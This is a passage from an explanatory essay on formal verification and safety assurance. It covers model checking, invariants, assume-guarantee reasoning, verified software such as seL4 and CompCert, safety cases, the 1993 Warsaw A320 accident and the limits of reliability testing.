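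Now suppose the train is at a junction where it can enter section X or section Y, and X is permanently closed. In the original model, a joint step with X's controller is impossible, so the train can only enter Y. In the refined model, the train can start by sending a message to X, and then it waits forever for an answer. Each exchange is a correct refinement by itself, but the combination has a deadlock that the original model didn't have. Sifakis gives an abstract example with the same flaw.

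The levels also preserve computed values better than timing. Programs in ordinary languages do not specify how long their steps take, and the time a processor needs for a simple instruction depends on where the data are in memory. According to Sifakis, the longest time can be ten times the shortest.

### BIP, a theory of how to connect components

The components of a circuit typically share a clock, but whole systems combine parts that run at their own pace and communicate in many different ways. In *A Dialogue with Professor Joseph Sifakis about Concurrent Systems Specification and Verification*, Sifakis told Calude that theories with only one way of composing parts lead to complicated designs, because engineers have to add components just to manage the interaction. To avoid this, he and colleagues at Verimag developed the language BIP (behavior, interaction, priority).

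The behavior of each basic component is a transition system whose steps are labeled with the component's ports. An interaction is a set of ports that fire together. In *Contributions to the Rigorous Design of Concurrent Component-Based Software and Systems* (Bliudze, 2024), an interaction can happen if the list of interactions includes it and every component with a port in it is ready to take the corresponding step. All those components then take their steps, and the rest stay in their current states.

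For the railway, we can give the controller two ports, grant and release. Train 1 then has the interactions {request₁}, {enter₁, grant} and {leave₁, release}, and train 2 has three of the same form. To add a train, an engineer writes three more interactions without changing the controller or the other trains.

The same notation covers looser forms of cooperation, such as broadcast. Suppose a station display should change when a train leaves, but the train should never have to wait for the display. An engineer lists both {leave₁, release} and {leave₁, release, update}. The display can join in if it is ready, and otherwise the train leaves without it.

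Priorities determine which interaction occurs when several are possible at once. With a rule that prefers the larger of the two sets, the display always changes when it can. If train 1 is an express, a rule can prefer {enter₁, grant} to {enter₂, grant}. In the table above, this removes only the step from state 4 to state 8. All eight states remain reachable, because train 2 can still enter while train 1 is away.

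Bliudze also proves that priorities never cause a deadlock. If some interactions are possible in a given state, at least one of them has no better possible alternative, because the preferences contain no cycles. The priorities can't block that interaction, so the system can move. An engineer can therefore use priorities to tune the order of events without checking for new deadlocks.

Sifakis calls the rules that connect components "glue" and separates them strictly from the components' behavior. He requires that engineers be able to flatten a nested design, replacing several layers of glue with a single layer over the basic components. He argues that almost every other framework fails either this requirement or its converse, that engineers be able to connect components a few at a time. BIP doesn't fully meet the flattening requirement either, since Bliudze gives an example of a BIP component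 that cannot be flattened. Sifakis also reports that interactions and priorities together can express every kind of glue his general definition allows, but neither can do so alone.

Keeping the glue separate lets engineers reuse solutions. In Bliudze's example, three processes are each either asleep or working. One coordinator, much like the trains' controller, keeps processes 1 and 2 from working at the same time, and another does the same for processes 2 and 3. Bliudze proves that applying both coordinators preserves both guarantees. Processes 1 and 3 can still work at the same time unless a third coordinator prevents it.

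The theorem covers safety properties but not the absence of deadlocks. Bliudze illustrates this with a lift that must obey two rules: ignore calls from outside the cabin when it is full, and always serve calls from the second floor before any others. If the lift is full and someone calls from the second floor, no step satisfies both rules, so a model that enforces them reaches a deadlock. Composing the rules thus reveals a contradiction in the requirements before anyone builds the lift.

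Basu, Bensalem and colleagues tried BIP on Dala, an autonomous robot, in *Rigorous Component-Based System Design Using the BIP Framework* (2011). They rebuilt the software for its sensors, navigation, wheels and power supply from 268 basic components and 1,141 connectors, each defining one or more interactions. The robot may start driving to a target only after three other services have run successfully, including one that sets its speed. The team enforced this rule with a single connector, without having to change the services.

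They found and corrected two deadlocks, one in the module that emulates communication with an orbiter and one in navigation. They also reported how long it took to check each of the eight modules for deadlocks:

| Module | Estimated states | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | about 10⁹ | 14 seconds |
| Navigation | about 10¹⁴ | 8 minutes 16 seconds |
| Laser sensors | more than 10²¹ | 1 minute 22 seconds |

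The laser module has millions of times as many states as the navigation module but took a sixth of the time to analyze. The team's tool reasons from the components and their connections instead of listing the combined states, so the system's structure affects the analysis time more than the number of states does.

The people who tested BIP on the robot had also developed it, which limits the evidence. They report checking three of the eight modules together for deadlock, but not all eight. The model's components also run about 280,000 lines of existing C and C++ code as parts of their steps. Checking the model shows that these pieces of code run in a permitted order, but not that each computes the right thing.

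BIP's tools can turn a model into programs that run on several computers and exchange messages, which reintroduces the problem of the junction. The tools solve it by adding two layers of components. One detects which interactions are possible, and the other resolves conflicts between them, so no component commits to a partner that will never respond.

### Time, probability and continuous motion

The railway model has no clock, probabilities or speeds, but computer scientists have extended transition systems to include all of these. A timed automaton has clocks that can be read and reset at each step. Sifakis uses one with four states and one clock to model a delay of one time unit in an on-off signal, provided that the signal changes at most once per unit. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (Schwammberger and Klös, 2022) uses an extended timed automaton to model a self-driving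 car at an intersection, with four phases from "far away" to "on crossing". Time makes it harder to reason about worst cases, because a system that meets its deadlines when every action takes as long as possible may miss one when some action finishes early. Probabilistic models attach a likelihood to each alternative. If one radio message in a hundred gets lost, independently of the others, the chance of losing three in a row is one in a million. Hybrid models combine discrete states with quantities that follow differential equations. A train that travels at 30 meters per second and brakes at 1 meter per second squared needs 30²/2 = 450 meters to stop. An engineer can use a hybrid model of the railway to calculate how far from the section a train must start braking if the controller is busy, which is impossible with the 18-state model.

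## Proving safety from the model of a digital system

The table of the two-train railway is already a safety proof, but nobody could write out such a table for a processor by hand. A program can list every state of a moderately large system, and some proofs cover every state without listing them.

### Exhaustive search

To check a safety property, a model checker takes a transition system and a condition for the bad states, such as "both trains on the section". It then does the following:

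1. Put the initial states in a queue.
2. Take the first state out of the queue, and stop if it is bad.
3. Otherwise, work out every state that can follow it in one step. Add those that are new to the queue, and note which state each of them came from.
4. Return to step 2 until the queue is empty.

No state enters the queue twice, so the search of a finite model always ends. If the queue empties before the program finds a bad state, the program has examined every reachable state, and the property holds in every run, however long. For the two-train railway, it examines eight states and the 14 steps between them. If the program finds a bad state, it uses its notes to print the run from the start to that state, which engineers call a counterexample. Because the queue orders states by their distance from the start, no shorter run reaches a bad state.

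Suppose a programmer splits the entering step in two, so that a train first checks whether the controller is free and only then enters and sets it to busy. The model checker returns a six-step counterexample in which both trains request the section, both check and find the controller free, and both enter. If the gap between checking and entering lasts a few milliseconds, testers might run the railway for years without a collision. An engineer can go through the six steps by hand and see that checking and entering must be a single step.

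Model checkers can also check properties that aren't about bad states, such as "every waiting train eventually enters". A counterexample is then an infinite run, which in a finite model can take the form of a loop. The original railway is safe, but nothing in the model makes it fair. It can go from state 3 in the table to state 4, then 6, then back to 3, so train 1 requests, enters and leaves over and over while train 2 waits.

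### Searching many states at once

A program that stores states one at a time soon runs out of memory. Symbolic methods instead store a formula that describes a whole set of states. With 20 trains, the short condition "controller free and no train on the section" covers 1,048,576 states. The program uses the formula for the states found so far to calculate a formula for everything reachable in one more step, and it stops when a step adds nothing new. Clarke and colleagues trace the idea to Kenneth McMillan, a graduate student in 1987, and report that people used it to check examples with more than 10²⁰ states. The method works only while the formulas stay short. For circuits that multiply numbers, the classic kind of formula grows exponentially with the number of bits.

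Another approach limits the length of the runs. The engineer picks a number k, and the program writes a formula for "a run of k steps that begins in an initial state and passes through a bad one":

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ))

Here I(s) means that s is an initial state, and T(s, t) means that there is a step from s to t. A solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, then searches for such a run. With the faulty controller, it finds no such run for k = 5 and finds the collision for k = 6. Finding no run proves safety only if every reachable state lies within k steps of an initial state. Three steps are enough for the correct two-train railway, but the number needed for a large system may be enormous or unknown.

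### Proving safety on a simpler model

Engineers can also shrink the model before they search it by replacing it with an abstraction. Let h be the function that translates detailed states into abstract ones. For any run s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ of the detailed model, h(s₀) is an initial state of the abstraction, and the abstraction has a step from each translated state to the next, so h(s₀) → h(s₁) → … → h(sₙ) is a run of the abstraction. A state is bad exactly when its translation is bad, so if the detailed model can reach a bad state, the abstraction can too. Therefore, if no bad state is reachable in the abstraction, none is reachable in the detailed model.

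The argument doesn't work in reverse, because the abstraction may have runs that match no detailed run. Suppose we describe the railway only by whether no train, one train or several trains are on the section. In this abstraction a train can always enter, so the section can go from "none" to "one" to "several", which is a collision. Replaying that run in the detailed model fails at the second entry, because the controller is busy by then. The counterexample is spurious because it comes from detail the abstraction leaves out.

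The failed replay also shows which detail was missing. If we add the controller's state to the abstraction, only the combinations "free, none" and "busy, one" remain reachable. Both are safe, so the railway is safe for any number of trains. Clarke and others automated this loop of searching, replaying and adding detail. With infinitely many states, the loop may never end, since each round can produce another spurious counterexample.

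Anything that never happens in an abstraction of a system never happens in the system itself, but the abstraction may allow things the system can't do. For example, an abstract lift may be able to reach the fifth floor when the real one can't.

### Inductive invariants

The proof for any number of trains doesn't need a search at all. An inductive invariant is a condition J that satisfies three requirements:

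- J is true in every initial state.
- If J is true in a state, it is true after every step from that state.
- Every state in which J is true has the safety property we want.

The first two requirements imply, by induction on the steps of a run, that J holds in every reachable state, so the third implies that the safety property holds there too.

Let m be the number of trains on the section. The property we want, "m is at most 1", can't serve as J. It is true at the start but fails the second requirement, because it allows a state in which the controller is free, one train is on the section and another is waiting. The railway can never get into that state, but from it the waiting train could enter and make m equal to 2.

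We therefore need a stronger J: if the controller is free, no train is on the section, and if it is busy, exactly one is. At the start the controller is free and every train is away, so J is true. That leaves the three kinds of step:

- Request: neither the controller nor m changes, so J stays true.
- Enter: the controller must be free, so m is 0 beforehand. Afterwards the controller is busy and m is 1.
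- Leave: the controller must be busy, so m is 1 beforehand. Afterwards the controller is free and m is 0.

J implies that m is at most 1, which completes the proof. The proof is the same length for two trains as for two million, although with two million trains the railway has too many reachable states to list.

J also explains why the railway is safe. Trains cannot collide because the controller's state always matches the number of trains on the section. In *Formal Artifacts as Explanations for System Correctness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Mitsch proposes using invariants in this way to explain safety to certification authorities. An inspector can check the three requirements without repeating the search for J.

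Finding J is usually the hard part, but sometimes a program can calculate a suitable invariant. We start with the bad states, in which m is 2 or more, and find the other states that can lead to them. Only entering raises m, and it needs a free controller, so these other states are the ones with a free controller and a train already on the section. No new states lead to these, so the calculation stops. The initial state isn't among the states collected, which proves safety. In the remaining states, there is no train on the section when the controller is free and at most one when it is busy. This condition is slightly weaker than J but also inductive. For programs with unlimited memory, the calculation may never stop, and no method finds an invariant for every safe program, because such a method would solve Turing's halting problem.

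Mitsch applies the same three requirements to machines in motion. For example, a train moving at speed v brakes at 1 meter per second squared, at distance d from a section it must not enter. The condition "d is at least 0" isn't inductive, because it holds for a train one meter away at full speed, which can't stop in time. The condition "d is at least v²/2" is inductive while the train brakes, because d and v²/2 both shrink at the rate v, so their difference stays constant. At 30 meters per second, this gives the 450 meters calculated earlier.

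A proof of this kind can also succeed for the wrong reason. If an engineer left the entering step out of the model, "never two trains on the section" would be true because no train could ever move onto it. Mitsch calls for tools that show a proof isn't empty in this way. One simple check is to test with a model checker whether at least one train can reach the section.

People have also proved theorems of this type about real designs. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) reports a refinement proof for a chip whose cores execute instructions out of order. The theorem holds for any number of cores and any buffer size. AI agents wrote most of the proof and, while doing so, found a mistake in the out-of-order core's specification.

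### Proofs about one part at a time

A single invariant for a large system can become as complicated as the system. Assume-guarantee reasoning divides the proof among the parts. Write ⟨q⟩ A ⟨p⟩ for "A satisfies p in any surroundings that satisfy q", and A ∥ B for A and B running side by side. The simplest rule has two premises and a conclusion:

- ⟨true⟩ B ⟨q⟩
- ⟨q⟩ A ⟨p⟩
- Therefore ⟨true⟩ A ∥ B ⟨p⟩

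"True" is a condition that every environment satisfies, so B has to satisfy q whatever happens around it.

In the railway, let B be the controller and let q be "grants and releases alternate, beginning with a grant". The controller can grant only when it is free and release only when it is busy, so it satisfies q whatever the trains do. Let A be all the trains. Each train enters only together with a grant and leaves only together with a release, so the number of trains on the section equals the number of grants minus the number of releases so far. If q holds, this difference is always 0 or 1, which gives p, "never two trains on the section". An engineer who later installs a controller that also keeps a log needs to check only that it still satisfies q.

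Often each part relies on the other. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, gives the rule for this case: if A guarantees p assuming q, and B guarantees q assuming p, then together they guarantee both, "under various technical conditions". Without those conditions, the argument can be circular. Suppose two signals are each wired to show whatever the other shows. Signal A stays red as long as B is red, and B stays red as long as A is red. Both guarantees hold when both signals are red, but also when both are green, because then neither assumption is true. The guarantees therefore don't prove that either signal is red.

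A delay makes the circular argument valid. If both signals start red and each copies what the other showed one tick earlier, neither can be the first to turn green, so both stay red forever. In general, A must satisfy p up to step k + 1 whenever q has held up to step k, and B must satisfy q up to step k + 1 whenever p has held up to step k. We can then prove by induction on time that p and q always hold.

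Even this doesn't help with guarantees that something will eventually happen. Suppose a line has two single-track sections, X in the west and Y in the east, each with a controller like the one above. Train 1 travels east through X and then Y, and train 2 travels west through Y and then X. A train leaves a section only when it can enter the next one. Each controller is correct, and each train gets through if it has the line to itself. But if train 1 enters X while train 2 enters Y, each waits for the other's section and neither ever moves again. Both trains still satisfy the guarantee that they will leave their section if the other becomes free, because neither section ever does.

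The deadlock does not involve a collision, so an engineer who checked only for collisions would miss it. A model checker finds it after two steps if it is set to look for states with no next step. One fix is to make every train reserve all the sections it needs before it enters any, always in the same order, such as X before Y. If the sections are numbered in that order, the train holding the highest-numbered reservation still needs only higher-numbered sections, which are all free, so at least one train can always proceed. The maker of a single train has no reason to adopt this rule, since a train running alone works without it.

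### Why regulators certify whole aircraft

Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, uses failures of composition to explain why regulators examine complete systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes and engines but not the components inside them. Rushby writes that engineers can predict the behavior of a whole from its parts "most of the time", but safety has to hold all the time. When safety fails, investigators generally find an interaction that nobody had expected.

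Some of these interactions happen through paths that nobody knew existed. When an autopilot shares a computer with other programs, a fault in it could overwrite their memory or use up all the processor's time. Aircraft makers prevent this by partitioning, in which a small, trusted kernel and special network hardware keep the programs as separate as if each had its own computer. Partitioning alone can guarantee that no information flows from one program to another, which is enough for some security properties. It can't guarantee most safety properties, because these depend on what the programs compute and what they send each other through the intended channels.

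Assume-guarantee reasoning is the established way to handle the proper channels. Rushby objects that it takes too much foresight. The makers of two general-use components don't know about each other, so one component's guarantees would fit the other's assumptions only by luck. The first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself less than a minute after launch in 1996, is a famous example of a mismatch. Its navigation software came from Ariane 4, whose flight path kept one speed-related value small enough for a 16-bit number. Ariane 5 flew a different path, the value became too large, and both the main navigation computer and its identical backup shut down.

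Rushby offers a partial answer that builds on a proposal by his colleague Natarajan Shankar. The maker of A writes down an ideal environment E and proves that A works in it. Anyone who later supplies a real B only has to show that B refines E. The best E puts as few requirements as possible on B, and Rushby suggests using a program to help find it.

He demonstrates this on a self-checking pair, in which two identical processors calculate the same function f(x) and a checker raises an alarm if the results differ. A distributor supplies both processors with the input x. Rushby first assumed nothing and had a solver look for a run in which the output was wrong and no alarm went off. He added an assumption to exclude that run and tried again, until the solver found nothing more. These were the dangerous cases:

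- Both processors are faulty and produce the same wrong result.
- The distributor sends two different wrong inputs to two sound processors, and f happens to give the same result for both.
- The distributor sends the right input to a faulty processor and a wrong one to a sound processor, and the results agree.
- The distributor sends the same wrong input to both processors.

Rushby considers the cases with double faults improbable. The case with two sound processors is easier to overlook. If f rounds temperatures and the true reading is 25 degrees, wrong inputs of 19.6 and 20.4 both give 20, so the checker detects no fault. The solver found this case because Rushby had left f unspecified. Testing the design with a simple stand-in such as f(x) = x + 1 would not have revealed it, because different inputs then always give different results. To fix the problem, each processor can send the checker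 its input as well as its result. Both processors could still receive the same wrong input, and the user of the pair has to assess that danger.

Contract-based design addresses the objection about foresight by changing the order of the work. The system designer first divides the system's requirements into contracts, each with an assumption and a guarantee, and checks that the contracts together imply the requirements. Suppliers then build to their own contracts without knowing each other. A component can replace another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A brake that stops a train within 400 meters can replace one that needs 450, unless the new brake needs dry rails and the old one did not. Mitsch describes such contracts for robots and vehicles. For example, the contract for a moving obstacle gives the region it can reach within a certain time, and the robot's controller only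 has to keep the robot out of that region.

This works well for parts made to order, but it leaves the designer to foresee how the parts might affect each other. If one box heats its neighbor until the neighbor fails, no contract is broken unless somebody thought to mention temperature. In 2011, Rushby described modular certification of safety as generally infeasible "at present", treating it as a research problem rather than an impossibility.

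### What people have proved about real software

The seL4 kernel is a strong example of the partitioning that Rushby wanted. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) puts the effort at about two person-years to build it and 20 to verify it. *Paper Notes* (Lin, 2026), summarizing the original 2009 publication, gives about 8,700 lines of C, 200,000 lines of proof (about 23 for each line of C), and 11 person-years of proof work specific to seL4.

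The central theorem, functional correctness, states that the C code refines an abstract specification, meaning that it does only what the specification allows. According to the seL4 project, further proofs show for some configurations that the machine code implements the C code. Other proofs show that the kernel stops programs from changing data without authorization (integrity), blocking each other's access to resources (availability) or learning each other's secrets (confidentiality). Not every platform and configuration has all these proofs, and all of them depend on assumptions about the hardware.

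The project reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code, now about 10,000 lines, since 2009. People did find defects in unverified configurations, such as the multicore one, in the boot code, and in the assumptions about hardware. The project is judging its own work, but the contrast is informative because the same developers wrote both the verified and unverified code.

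CompCert is a compiler that translates C into machine code. Its proof shows that the machine code behaves as the C program prescribes, so a property proved of the C program also holds for the machine code. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) says the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports the effort as six years, which probably means person-years, since it also reports seL4's 20 person-years as 20 years. Researchers who tested C compilers with random programs spent about six years of processor time on CompCert. As of early 2011, its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which they could find no wrong translations.

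These proofs took so much work that few others followed. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small program called a proof checker rejects every invalid proof. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* on proofs for 123 open-source libraries that it produced with the company Theorem. The proofs reportedly total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026) and took a few weeks (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026).

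The team started from existing fuzz harnesses, which are short programs that feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes. They compiled each harness and its library into one program for RISC-V processors, and software turned it into a theorem. Anthropic's model Claude then wrote the proof. Lim and colleagues describe exactly what the theorems cover:

- For every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, with no invalid memory access and no failed internal check.
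- This holds for every response of the operating system and every memory layout that the model allows.
- The programs are single-threaded, and there are 239 of them across the 123 libraries.

Some harnesses also check that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, and the proof then covers this too. Claude found hundreds of bugs along the way and patched them before continuing, so in those cases the theorem is about the repaired library, not the one people had installed. Proof attempts failed for some programs, and Anthropic published their specifications as well.

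A harness is a single, fixed user of the library, and Lim and colleagues constructed an example to show what such a proof can miss. Their small library reads data from a buffer in chunks, but it mistakenly checks the size of each request against the whole buffer instead of the part that remains. The harness reads only once, so it never crashes, and the proof succeeds. But a user that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte buffer gets 16 bytes from beyond its end, which could expose other data. In assume-guarantee terms, the proof shows that the library works in one particular environment.

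Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that allow every legal sequence of calls and so play the role of Shankar's ideal environment E. They have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as open challenges, because a proof for one must cover call sequences of any length. Another route is to give each function its own contract. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes such proofs for parts of a widely used decompression library. AI agents wrote the proofs, while people kept authority over the specifications.

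*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reports proofs about the encryption code of the messaging app Signal, down to its machine code. The proofs cover properties such as forward secrecy, which keeps old messages secret even if someone later steals the keys. They run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library. The researchers, quoted in Tom's Hardware, spent most of their effort on writing specifications, not proofs. To test their method, they put two repaired bugs back into the code, and the system proved the resulting program insecure in both cases (ETV Bharat, *AlphaProof Code*, 2026).

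## From a proof about a model to a safety argument about a real system

The proofs about seL4 and Signal depend on assumptions that people have to trust, such as the rules for how a processor behaves. A railway that wanted to use proven software would have to justify such assumptions. It would also have to show that meeting the specification keeps trains apart, because a specification can be wrong.

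Engineers set out this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. They have to state the use and the setting because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, as the National Research Council pointed out in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007).

### The links in a safety case

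Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, a report they revised in 2025, describe how engineers build such arguments for flight controls and nuclear shutdown systems. For a railway with a single-track section, the steps would look like this:

1. Hazards: list the circumstances that could lead to harm, such as two trains on the section at once.
2. Surroundings: state what has to be true outside the controller. For example, drivers obey red signals, every train can brake at 1 meter per second squared, and the track detectors notice every train.
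3. Requirements: state what the controller must bring about in the world to exclude the hazards, such as "no train enters an occupied section".
4. Specification: state how the controller must respond to its inputs, such as "show green only if the detectors report an empty section and the other signal is red".
5. Implementation: write the code and build the hardware.

Let C describe what the code does, S be the specification, A the assumptions about the surroundings and R the requirements. Two links can be deductive: C implies S, which is the kind of refinement proved for seL4, and A and S together imply R. If both proofs succeed, R holds whenever A is true and the machine behaves as C describes. Bloomfield and Rushby add a third task, showing that any part of the implementation that nobody required does no harm. For instance, a program that needs one function from a software library usually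 includes the whole library.

The remaining links are empirical, so somebody has to measure the trains' brakes, test the detectors and check that the processor behaves as its manual describes. If wet leaves on the rails halve the braking deceleration to 0.5 meters per second squared, a train at 30 meters per second needs 900 meters to stop instead of 450. It may then pass a red signal and enter an occupied section, although the controller worked correctly and both proofs are still valid.

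There is no proof that the list of hazards is complete either. Engineers use methods such as HAZOP, in which they ask what would happen if each of a system's outputs were late, wrong or absent. For AI systems, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest also asking questions such as what would happen if the output were a lie. They also warn against drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. When researchers examined a machine-learning prescription-monitoring system together with the people and institutions around it, they found previously unrecognized hazards.

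A safety case arranges claims and evidence in a hierarchy. The top claim, such as "trains will not collide on this section", rests on narrower claims, which rest on still narrower ones or on evidence. If the top claim depends on ten others, and each has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 10%. A machine-checked proof can make one of the ten almost certain, but it leaves the other nine as uncertain as before.

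### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, killing two of the 70 people on board. The official account is *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994).

After landing, an A320 slows down with wheel brakes, thrust reversers, which direct the engines' thrust forward, and ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift so that the aircraft's weight settles on the wheels. Reversers and ground spoilers would be dangerous in flight, so the aircraft's computers allow them only on the ground. A computer has to infer from sensors whether the aircraft is on the ground, and the A320 used these conditions:

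- Reversers: the shock absorbers of both main landing gear legs are compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each leg.
- Ground spoilers: the same condition, or wheels on both sides turning faster than 72 knots.

Earlier flights had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can cost an aircraft lift, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than usual. As a storm front crossed the airport, the wind turned, giving the aircraft an 18-knot tailwind at touchdown, above the 10-knot limit. The pilot banked to the right against the crosswind, and the right leg touched down first, 770 meters along the 2,800-meter runway. The left leg did not register contact until nine seconds and 755 meters later, because the aircraft was still fast enough for its wings to carry much of its weight.

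The spoilers were fully up two seconds after that, and the reversers reached full power three seconds later. The wheel brakes, which work only once the wheels are turning fast enough, took about four seconds to start. Water covered the runway, and the tires partly slid on it. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 meters beyond it.

The nine seconds mattered because, by a rough calculation, the aircraft might just have stopped in time if full braking had been available at once. It later slowed by about 2.1 meters per second squared on average. At that rate, it would have needed about 1,800 meters to stop from its speed at first contact, and it had 2,030 meters of runway left.

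The Main Commission found that the aircraft was serviceable and listed no computer malfunction among its findings. The recorded times also fit the rules, because nothing deployed before the left leg registered contact. The engineers had used "both legs are compressed" to stand for "the aircraft is on the runway", and this involves two assumptions about the world:

- If both legs are compressed, the aircraft is on the runway. This was true, and it prevented the reversers from deploying in the air.
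- If the aircraft is on the runway, both legs will soon be compressed. This was false for a fast landing on one leg with a tailwind, and the braking depended on it.

Proving that the code met its specification could not have revealed the false assumption, because a model of the code does not represent wings, tailwinds or water.

The wrong assumption was only part of the cause. The Main Commission mainly blamed the crew's decisions, since their instruments showed the tailwind and they could still have aborted the landing. It listed as contributing factors the limits on braking and a manual that gave too little information about how a faster approach lengthens the landing. It recommended that Airbus consider letting crews override the conditions in an emergency. This would have helped in Warsaw, but it would also bring back some of the danger of deployment in flight.

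### What testing can establish

Testing the finished system in its real surroundings might avoid these assumptions, but showing that failures are very rare takes too many hours. If a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). This chance is about 5% when λ = 3/T, so an engineer who sees no failures in T hours can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/T. Showing in this way that the rate is below 10⁻⁸ per hour takes 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for one unit.

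Regulators require even lower failure rates for airliners. Their standard is that no catastrophic failure is expected in the whole life of all aircraft of one type, which Bloomfield and Rushby put at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights. That implies a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour, which would take about 340,000 years of testing to demonstrate.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, does a similar calculation for a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. The paper also examines two ways of shortening the test.

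One approach is to repair bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. In an experiment with one small program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extrapolating this trend, Butler and Finelli calculated that the program would need 23 repairs to become reliable enough, and that the last of these bugs alone would take 340,000 years to find.

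The other is to run two separately written programs side by side. If each fails once in 10,000 hours and they fail independently, both fail in the same hour only once in 10⁸ hours. Testers can check the failure rate of a single program in about three and a half years. But to check independence, they would have to measure how often the two programs fail together, which would again take 34,000 years. Different programmers may well make the same mistakes, so it isn't safe to assume independence.

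Systems that rarely have to act can be tested in less time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program with one input per day could reach the same standard with 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs per second, so its testing can't be shortened in this way.

The requirement is also easier to meet for cars, because people accept more deaths on the road. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, American roads see a little over ten deaths per billion miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause at most one death per billion miles would take three billion miles without a death. A fleet of 10,000 cars could drive that far at 300,000 miles each, but only by exposing the public to the unproven cars. After a major software update, it would also be unclear whether the old miles still count.

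All these figures depend on the tests resembling real use, the testers recognizing every failure and the future resembling the past. An A320 test program that stayed within the 10-knot tailwind limit would not have included the conditions of the Warsaw landing.

### What understanding adds

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what to expect of a system when all we know is that it has run for T hours without failing. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before the test, the chance that the system survives another t hours is T/(T + t). A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving a second year, and one chance in 11 of surviving the next ten years.

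The prediction is very different for an assessor who has good reasons to think that the system has no faults. Suppose they examine the design and are 95% confident that it contains none. Bloomfield and Rushby report that T hours without failure then support a prediction of about 10T more failure-free hours. We can check this by assuming that any fault present has the failure rate that makes the prediction most wrong. The chance of a failure in the next 10T hours is then still under 4%, compared with 91% for an assessor with no other information.

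An airline can therefore start with a small fleet, for which 10,000 hours of testing might justify the first year's 100,000 hours of flying. If that year passes without failures, it helps to justify the second, when more aircraft are in service. But the method works only if there are good grounds for the 95%, and no formula can provide them, so the assessors have to judge how good the proofs, reviews and hazard analysis are. The method would also be badly wrong if they had missed something like the tailwind, because every successful landing in normal weather would increase their confidence.

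In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has its critical properties. They argue that nobody knows this about neural networks, so there are no grounds for high confidence that a network is free of faults. They would therefore treat the network as untrusted and use checks outside it to prevent harm, an approach they call the "safe use of AI" as opposed to "safe AI".

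This is easiest to apply when a system has a definite purpose, because engineers can then list its hazards. They struggle even to specify a correct result for a general-purpose language model that writes software, answers letters and does research, so the safety case lacks its first step.

### Which evidence a system allows

Sifakis compared the evidence that tests can provide for six kinds of system. This was his view in 2023:

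| System | Property | Who or what judges the results | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar System | Newton's theory | Measurements | Conclusive |
| Flight controller | Safety properties | Automated analysis of runs | Conclusive |
| Human population | Response to a treatment, such as a vaccine | Experts analyzing clinical data | Statistical |
| Image classifier | Correct label, cat or dog | A person, by clear criteria | Statistical, with a question mark |
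| Simulated self-driving cars | Formal rules, such as traffic rules | Automated analysis of runs | Statistical, with a question mark |
| ChatGPT | Suitable answers to questions | A person, by subjective criteria | No objective evidence |

The question marks are there because the results may not be reproducible. Sifakis considers a test method objective only if two equally thorough sets of tests give similar scores. Vaccine trials can meet this standard, but nobody had a comparable way to draw a representative sample of images or driving situations.

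Several of these entries are open to dispute. Mercury's orbit has already given us reason to doubt the word "conclusive", and the Warsaw example shows that even very strong evidence about a flight controller's logic isn't evidence about landings.

The entry for self-driving cars is about simulation, and the question mark seems right there. On real roads, traffic supplies the sample, so a large fleet can provide ordinary statistical evidence without a theory of driving situations. This evidence covers only the roads and weather the fleet has driven in, and it's much better at showing how often cars crash than at ruling out a rare kind of crash.

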